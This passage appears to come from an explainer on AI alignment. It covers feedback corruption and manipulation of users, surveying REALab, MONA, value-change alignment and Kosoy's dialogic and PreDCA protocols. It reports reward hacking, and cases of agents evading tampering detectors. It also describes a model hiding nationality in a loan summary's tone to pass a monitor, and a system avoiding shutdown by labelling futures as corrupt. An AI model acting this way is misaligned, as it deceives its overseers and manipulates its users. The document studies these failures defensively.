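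The detector was a neural network that recognized tampering by an earlier agent almost perfectly. A new agent, trained with a penalty from this detector, learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. Similarly, penalizing an assistant whenever a classifier recognizes manipulation might produce an assistant whose manipulation the classifier misses.

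These experiments used two training runs per method, and the approval came from a network trained on the true reward. Uesato and colleagues say their assumption doesn't strictly hold in REALab, so the method tolerates some violations. But displacing a block shifts whatever rating it stores. This effect is closer to the second row of the earlier table than to the last, so the experiments give little evidence about persuasion that makes people approve of the persuasion itself.

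### Short horizons with approval of each step

The approval agents in REALab tampered when they came across an opportunity, but they didn't go looking for one. *MONA*, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, builds on this effect. Its developers at Google DeepMind train a system to maximize only the reward for its current step. To keep the system from being short-sighted, an overseer adds an approval score for how useful the step seems for the future. The objective for step $i$ is

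$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add all the rewards of later steps.

Suppose the assistant shows the woman a frightening picture on Monday and offers her safety upgrades on Tuesday. If training rewards the total number of upgrades she accepts, showing the picture is rewarded for the upgrades she accepts on Tuesday. With a one-step objective, the only reward for showing it is the overseer's approval on Monday. An overseer who sees no use for the picture has no reason to approve it, even without recognizing the plan as manipulation. The researchers use a causal diagram to prove that the system has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step.

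The method was tested in three settings. In one, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which poor programs could pass. When trained with the short horizon, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on independent ones.

In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The data was constructed so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. After ordinary training, the model described the finances of otherwise identical applicants more or less favourably depending on their nationality, and then used this tone to decide. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The short-horizon model made about the best decisions possible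 without using nationality.

The remaining setting was a grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could block a camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyzes data from the original experiments, in which a neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of episodes. With the short horizon and exact approval, it never cheated, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

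The protection depends on the source of the approval. When the researchers based approval of a loan summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden signal returned, because the summary could still influence that decision. An overseer must therefore rate a step by how useful it seems, not by its results. In the renovation, rating Monday's picture by Tuesday's sales would restore the incentive to frighten the woman.

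This method also prevents the system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. A short-horizon system would probably never learn such a move, but it can still do better than imitating an expert. If the overseer's approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each step, the trained system collects at least as much reward as the expert. In 2025, the researchers considered the method unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first.

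The loss may be acceptable for an assistant that chooses questions, since designers would probably want to block a question whose purpose no overseer can see. Obtaining good approval is a harder problem. Heath replaced exact approval in the grid world with the output of two small classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most results come from a single run. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so this experiment can't show whether learned approval is safe.

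### Values that legitimately change

Most of these methods treat the user's values as fixed and not to be disturbed by the system. This works when new facts change the user's mind. If the woman wants to keep the staircase only if it is sound, learning that the wood is rotten changes the best plan without changing her values. But people's values change too, often for good reasons. An assistant that serves the values she had when the renovation began, or those she would have had without the assistant, may be serving values she no longer holds.

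*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process to a dynamic-reward version, in which a person can hold different reward functions at different times and the system's actions can affect which one she holds. The same event can then receive different scores, depending on which of her reward functions is used.

Suppose the assistant considers three plans for the house and predicts how the woman will rate each one now and after living with it.

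| Plan | Rating by her present values | Rating by her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the house as it is | 5 | 5 |
| Build a workshop and teach her carpentry | 4 | 9 |
| Install an all-absorbing entertainment room | 1 | 10 |

If the assistant uses her present values, it leaves the house alone, and she never discovers carpentry. If it uses her later values, it installs the entertainment room. It could reject any plan that either set of values rates below leaving the house alone, but this rules out both changes. If it averages the two ratings, it chooses the workshop, which scores 6.5 against 5.5 for the entertainment room. But if the entertainment room were absorbing enough for her later self to rate it 13, it would have the higher average, so averaging rewards stronger influence on her values.

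*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. A better formula is unlikely to be enough, because the ratings in the example don't distinguish learning a craft from becoming addicted. Any rule that uses only these ratings has to treat the two alike, so someone still has to judge, as a censor does, which ways of changing a person are acceptable.

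As a partial remedy, the assistant could follow changes in the woman's values while getting no reward for causing them. It could update its estimate of her values every month but score each month's actions only by the estimate from the start of that month. If she took up carpentry through a friend, the assistant would soon build shelves for her tools. As long as it planned only one month ahead, it would have no reason to push her towards carpentry or entertainment. But her values might still change a lot over many months, and the assistant would have no way to know whether she would have endorsed the result.

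### Accidents and single messages

Removing the incentive to corrupt feedback doesn't make corruption rarer than it would be by chance. In REALab, the agent whose reward didn't depend on the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. An assistant with nothing to gain from frightening the woman may still frighten her with a catalogue picture of a sprinkler, and training that ignores corruption gives it no reason to avoid this.

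A plan that happens to look good at every step can do harm in the same way. *MONA* offers no guarantee against this, but it describes a harmful strategy as much less likely if the system has to find it by chance than if training searches for it.

Manipulation within a single rated step also remains possible. The short-horizon method can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply gets approval immediately. Similarly, a single message with a photograph of a burnt nursery above a question can corrupt the woman's judgment and win her approval at the same time. Decoupled approval helps if the photograph makes her rate everything more generously, but it can fail if the photograph makes her approve of similar ones.

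*MONA* recommends making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. The assistant could submit the picture and the wording of the question separately, so that a weak reason for including the picture would be easier to notice. But if the woman is the overseer, she has to see the picture to rate it. Someone else could rate it first, which would protect her from pictures that this reviewer rejects, but the assistant would then have an incentive to manipulate the reviewer.

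## One protocol that combines the safeguards

Each safeguard covers only some of the ways a system can corrupt its user, so Kosoy combined several in Dialogic Reinforcement Learning. In this protocol, the system and the user ask each other questions, and the system relies more on its own plans as it learns what the user knows and values. Kosoy published a preliminary description of the protocol and called the protocol the alignment scheme she found most promising at the time. Her later proposals instead infer the user's values from the time before the system started running.

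### Doing well by the user's own knowledge

The protocol aims for low subjective regret. Ordinary regret compares a system with the best policy for the world as it really is. Subjective regret compares it with the policy that is best given what the user knows and values:

$$\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[U(\pi')]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[U(\pi)].$$

Here $U$ measures how good an outcome is for her, and the averages use her beliefs. The system's regret must approach zero as it gives more and more weight to the distant future.

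Suppose the woman renovating her house thinks there is an 80% chance that her old staircase is sound. Restoring it is worth 10 points to her if it is sound and −20 if it is rotten, while a new staircase is worth 3. By her beliefs, restoring it is worth 4 points on average. If the assistant has the staircase inspected first, which lowers the total by 1 point, it can restore a sound staircase and replace a rotten one, which is worth 7.6 points on average. An assistant that restores the staircase without an inspection therefore has a subjective regret of 3.6. So even an assistant that starts from her beliefs has reason to gather evidence that could change them.

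Frightening her into agreement doesn't lower this regret, because the formula contains her values and not her approval. But the system has to learn her values from her answers, and it could still corrupt those answers.

The user's limited ability to calculate could also hold the system back. Kosoy's solution lets her beliefs refer to computations that she can't carry out. For example, she may believe that a beam is safe if a certain structural calculation gives a high enough load, and the assistant can then run the calculation for her.

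### A question from the system

The system asks its questions in a formal language that describes a model of the world. Each question is about something like the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity. The model includes the system's actions and observations, the user's values, the conversation itself, and the processes that could corrupt the user. The assistant could therefore ask the woman how likely she thinks it is that a question about fires late at night would distort her answer.

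One question goes through these steps:

1. The system draws candidate questions from a trusted base distribution and quantilizes over them.
2. It writes an annotation and a refutation of it.
3. The user judges the annotation and, if she accepts it and knows the answer, answers the question.
4. The system updates its estimates of her values and of what corrupts her.

Suppose the annotation reads, "How much more would you pay to restore the staircase than to replace it, if both were equally safe?" The refutation is that the formal question counts a staircase as restored even if only a third of the wood is original. The woman rejects the annotation because she cares about the original steps. The assistant then defines "restored" to mean that all the original steps remain, explains the new definition, and asks again. She accepts this version and answers 4,000 dollars.

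The assistant can now use "restored" in later questions without explaining it again. Kosoy expects the assistant and the user to develop a shared language this way, with each new concept building on ones they have already agreed on. The assistant could also define a concept by examples, such as ten staircases that count as restored. It must then generalize from them using only a restricted set of rules, because a richer set could include programs that pursue goals of their own.

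The system also learns over time which questions tend to corrupt the user. If the woman gives much higher figures after questions about accidents and returns to her old figures the next morning, the assistant can treat such questions as risky. But it can draw this conclusion only with prior assumptions about how people become corrupted, because of the no-free-lunch theorem described earlier.

### A question from the user

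The user can also question the system, both to give better answers and to stay informed about its plans. She asks in ordinary language, and the system translates her question into the formal language. It then gives her a justification and a refutation of the translation, again using quantilization. If she rejects the translation, she can make the system try again.

For example, the woman asks whether she will still be able to use the staircase when she is 80. The refutation is that the translation covers only whether she could climb it at all, when she meant climbing it every day without help. She accepts the corrected translation, and the assistant answers as well as it can. Some questions would require a formal proof, which the system may not find.

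The system may have to censor answers that describe a possible future in detail. For example, the assistant could tell her that she has a 70% chance of using the stairs every day, but withhold a vivid prediction of the illness that would stop her. It would also tell her that it had left something out.

### Refusals, reversals and contradictions

Kosoy wants to assume as little as possible about the user's competence. The user may refuse to answer, so the system can use only the answers it gets. Designers could assume that those answers are enough or accept a weaker regret bound. The weaker bound compares the system with a policy based on every answer it could have obtained, rather than on everything the user knows.

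She may also contradict herself. Her first answer about sprinklers implied that avoiding one fire is worth at least $150,000. If she then refuses to pay $50 to remove 1 chance in 1,000 of a fire, she implies a value below $50,000. The assistant would explain the conflict and ask her to resolve it.

If she changes her mind, the system uses the later answer. This gives her time to think, but some decisions can't wait. Kosoy therefore adds a commitment mechanism: the system asks for a committed answer only shortly before it has to begin something irreversible. If the builders will tear out the staircase on Friday, the assistant asks on Thursday. It also describes the trade-offs among her options, such as paying 500 dollars to delay the work for a month. She can still change a committed answer later. The system then can't guarantee the best overall result, but it should still do as well as possible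 given what has already happened.

A rule that favours later answers is risky if something has corrupted the user in the meantime. A frightened user may withdraw a sound answer, and the rule would then favour the corrupted one. The protocol has to recognize the corruption before it applies the rule.

### A later treatment of fickle users

People also change their minds in ways that don't follow from new evidence, so a user may not have one consistent set of beliefs against which to measure regret. In a later proposal, Kosoy treats the user at each point in the conversation as a separate player in a game, who judges the system's policy by her beliefs and values at that moment. The system's error at each point is the value that player judges it to lose compared with an equilibrium of the game. Regret is the sum of these errors over the points that actually occur.

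The assistant must therefore take into account how much the user trusts her future judgment. Suppose that, by her present beliefs, she would get 5 points if the assistant acted today. If it waits, she expects to get 8 points if she learns something useful and −4 if a salesman misleads her. With a 10% chance that he misleads her, waiting is worth 6.8 points, so the assistant waits. With a 30% chance, waiting is worth only 4.4 points, so it acts now. An assistant that takes this trust into account no longer needs the explicit commitment mechanism.

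This version also distinguishes improvements in the woman's beliefs about her values from changes in the values themselves. An inspection might teach her that she cares about the staircase's craftsmanship and not its age. A year with an absorbing entertainment system might instead make her stop caring about the house. The system has an incentive to encourage the first kind of change and avoid causing the second, but it still needs a way to tell them apart, since both may appear only as a new answer.

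The order of ordinary questions can affect answers too. The woman might offer $3,000 for the staircase after a question about her budget and $5,000 after a question about her childhood. Kosoy argues that if a user's beliefs are incoherent enough to allow several equally plausible interpretations, learning any of them should be good enough. This seems safe only if the system gains nothing by choosing the order. Otherwise, it could steer her towards the interpretation that is easiest to satisfy, as in the riggable learning that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

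### Systems that understand the user poorly

A subjective regret bound guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the system to model. The system could then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but unable to work out that it should avoid one. Kosoy also requires that running the system not leave the user worse off than following a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or imitating a person.

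Let $S$ be some future event, such as the arrival of a better assistant. One policy follows the baseline until $S$ and the other follows the learning system until $S$. Both then switch to the best policy by the user's beliefs. The system's dangerousness is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\text{baseline until }S)]-\mathbb{E}[U(\text{learning system until }S)].$$

If a month of doing nothing leads to a final value of 100 and a month with the assistant leads to 103, the assistant's dangerousness is −3. If the assistant removes a wall that holds up the roof and the final value drops to 40, its dangerousness is 60. The comparison continues after $S$ because an assistant might do no immediate damage but destroy opportunities that a better one could have used.

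Kosoy thinks a system could keep its dangerousness low by testing its predictions of the user's answers on randomly chosen questions and acting only on what those tests support. However, she sees a possible conflict with debate. A system can become certain how a user would answer a question, but it can't in the same way become certain that no rebuttal would change her answer. If the woman keeps her answer after 3,000 random rebuttals, the assistant can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 would change it. But an opponent in a debate searches for those rare rebuttals. Kosoy acknowledges that if the protocol needs debate, the bound on dangerousness seems infeasible.

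### The shutdown variant

The protocol also lets the user stop the system when the system's assumptions are wrong. The prior assigns a small probability to "universe W", in which all the other assumptions are false and shutting down is much better than anything else. The designers assume that the user understands the formal question "W?" perfectly without an annotation.

The system can shut down without asking this question, and does so if it estimates that the probability of a "yes", at any future point when the user is uncorrupted, exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 1%, a 2% chance that the woman would say yes next month is enough to shut the assistant down today. A clear pattern in the world that contradicts the design's assumptions also makes W more likely.

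A system might avoid shutdown by classifying too many futures as corrupt, because the human's answers in those futures wouldn't count. Kosoy therefore makes shutdown desirable in corrupt futures too.

Kosoy warns that this variant only adds protection to a system that is already close to safe. The user might confirm W only after a catastrophe, such as the system releasing other harmful AI systems. She would prefer the system to undo everything it has done and then shut down, but it is difficult to specify what undoing everything means.

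### How the safeguards depend on one another

The protocol needs several safeguards because they fail in different ways.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilization | Rare texts that corrupt the user and score highly | Misleading annotations that are common in the base distribution |
| Debate | Annotations that don't match the formal question | Texts that corrupt the user before she can weigh a reply |
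| Censoring | True answers that would corrupt the user | Dangers missing from the system's model of corruption |
| Baseline policy | Harmful physical actions while the system knows little | Harm through conversation |

Combining the safeguards also adds risk, because the user has to read more. In the earlier example, 1,000 quantilized questions had a total corruption risk of at most 10%. If the woman also reads an annotation and a refutation for each question, and each of these texts carries the same risk as a question, the bound rises to 30%. Kosoy allows the system to predict answers instead of asking for them. If the assistant can predict 900 of the 1,000, it asks only 100 questions, and the bound falls to 3%.

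A system that forecasts what its user will write after years of reflection may forecast a text from a future in which a hostile AI controls the user's answers. Kosoy argues that her later version resists this attack if the user already knows it is possible, because the system accounts for the user's current distrust of such answers.

The safeguards' largest shared weakness is the model of corruption they all use. Suppose the assistant has learned that frightening photographs distort the woman's answers, but wrongly treats long, dense arguments as harmless. It may then choose questions that need such arguments, include them in its replies, and trust the answers she gives after reading them. If the checks on questions, replies and answers each missed 10% of corrupting texts independently, 1 in 1,000 would get past all three, compared with 1 in 10 if they all miss the same texts because they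 use the same model.

The quantilizer's original bound doesn't depend on this model, so it still holds when the model is wrong. But Kosoy expects the system to use what it learns about corruption to make its questions safer and more effective. If it does this by selecting more aggressively among questions that the model classifies as safe, it loses this protection. Designers could keep the protection by fixing the base distribution and the quantilization fraction in advance, though this would make the system somewhat less useful.

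The model may also make the opposite error and treat the woman's sincere objections as signs of corruption, which is dangerous because the assistant may then ignore them. Making shutdown desirable in corrupt futures reduces this danger but doesn't help the assistant learn from the objections.

### What supports the design

No theorem covers the whole protocol. Proofs exist for the quantilization bounds and for the delegation guarantee described earlier. Kosoy has only sketched the shared language, the debates over annotations and the commitment mechanism.

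Other parts rest on assumptions. The most important is that useful questions are much easier to find than malicious ones. The design also assumes that the baseline is fairly safe and that the prior describes corruption well enough to learn from the user's answers.

One reader objected that a design with so many parts might benefit from a proof that it is the universal answer to a formal question. Kosoy replied that alignment involves many aspects of the world and may not reduce to a few simple assumptions. She explained that most parts of the design reflect something about the user. The dialogue treats the user as an agent that uses language, and the translation is necessary because designers don't know exactly how the user's language works. Quantilization, debate and censoring guard against the small fraction of inputs that can manipulate the user. The commitment mechanism reflects the user's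 limited access to their own knowledge and values. The baseline policy, and part of the need for quantilization, come from the assumption that the environment isn't entirely secure.

The reply gives a reason for each part, but it doesn't show that the parts work together. The conflict between debate and the bound on dangerousness suggests they may not.

### Inferring values from the user's past

Kosoy later proposed a protocol called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, and then renamed that Computational Superimitation. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, from 2023, she defines superimitation as pursuing the same goals as another agent, but significantly better. The system considers many hypotheses about the universe and does the following for each:

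1. It identifies the agents in that universe by looking for computations that behave as if they pursue goals.
2. It identifies the user among them, for example by the close loop in which she sees the system's outputs and it sees what she does. If there isn't exactly one such user, it discards the hypothesis.
3. It infers her utility function, which measures how much she values each outcome.

The system then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across all the remaining hypotheses.

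PreDCA favours utility functions that are simple and that the user's behaviour serves unusually well. If $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$, then

$$\Pr[U]\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_\pi[\,U(\pi)\ge U(\text{user's policy})\,]},$$

where $\pi$ is a random policy. Suppose "a safe house at a reasonable cost" takes 40 bits to describe, and one random policy in $2^{60}$ serves it as well as the woman's behaviour does. Its weight is $2^{20}$, or about a million. "Do exactly what she did" might take 500 bits, and if the random policies come from random programs, about one in $2^{500}$ would match her. Its weight is about 1, so the system strongly prefers the first explanation. If random policies are instead random sequences of actions, the system might prefer the second, because a long enough record of her behaviour would be even harder to match by chance.

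To prevent manipulation, the system uses only the user's past. It treats her as a program that determines what she would do in any situation, and tries to infer what that program was before the system began to influence her. Showing her a frightening photograph now can't change the values she held then, so the system gains nothing by changing her values. This requires no debates, annotations or limits on optimization.

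Even under this protocol, the system would learn corrupted values if an advertisement or an earlier assistant had already corrupted the woman's. It might also mislead her later to protect what she valued earlier. For example, if she came to want the entertainment room, it could lie to her about the price, unless her earlier values ruled out such deception.

In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Soto (2022) worries that the protocol would lock in people's present values, along with biases that even a good theory might mistake for values. He accepts that the inferred values would probably include leaving many decisions to future people. He also argues that the protocol's test for which computations the universe runs instead finds computations whose results the universe contains information about. Suppose one program halts exactly when another doesn't. If the universe runs only one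 of them, it still contains information about the other's result, so the test could count both as running.

His main concern is that the system must search an enormous space of hypotheses, and hostile agents could exploit some of them by posing as the user. The rules for excluding those hypotheses are still incomplete. This partly brings back the original problem, which is that a strong search finds rare and dangerous options.

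Kosoy describes the protocol as informal. Its proposed guarantee depends on a conjecture that two agents of a certain kind will reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar assumptions and share most of their evidence. It is unclear whether people are agents of this kind. In a review posted under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, praises the protocol for giving an AI an "unhackable pointer to human values". But he considers it mainly a proof of concept and expects better ideas to follow.

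Kosoy is now pessimistic about approaches based on corrigibility (accepting correction from people), though she thinks weak forms such as the Hippocratic principle may be feasible. She believes that aligning a full superintelligence through superimitation may be easier than aligning a more limited AI. She also proposes that a project with such a superintelligence should promise to use superhuman persuasion only with valid arguments for valid conclusions, and never against the interests of the person it persuades.

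Before relying on such a system, she would want a detailed mathematical theory, with assumptions supported by experiments and other sciences. She hopes people will eventually build superintelligence with Computational Superimitation or a successor. But if other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause, she would not commit to waiting for academic consensus. She supports a global moratorium that would also apply to her own group.

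Kosoy currently works mostly on the underlying theory. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for a third researcher in her group, she calls Physicalist Superimitation "one candidate approach". The group mainly studies how learning algorithms exploit structure in the world, how agents reason about their own computations, and how several learning agents interact. Recent work by Kosoy and her collaborators includes regret bounds for decisions under uncertain models.
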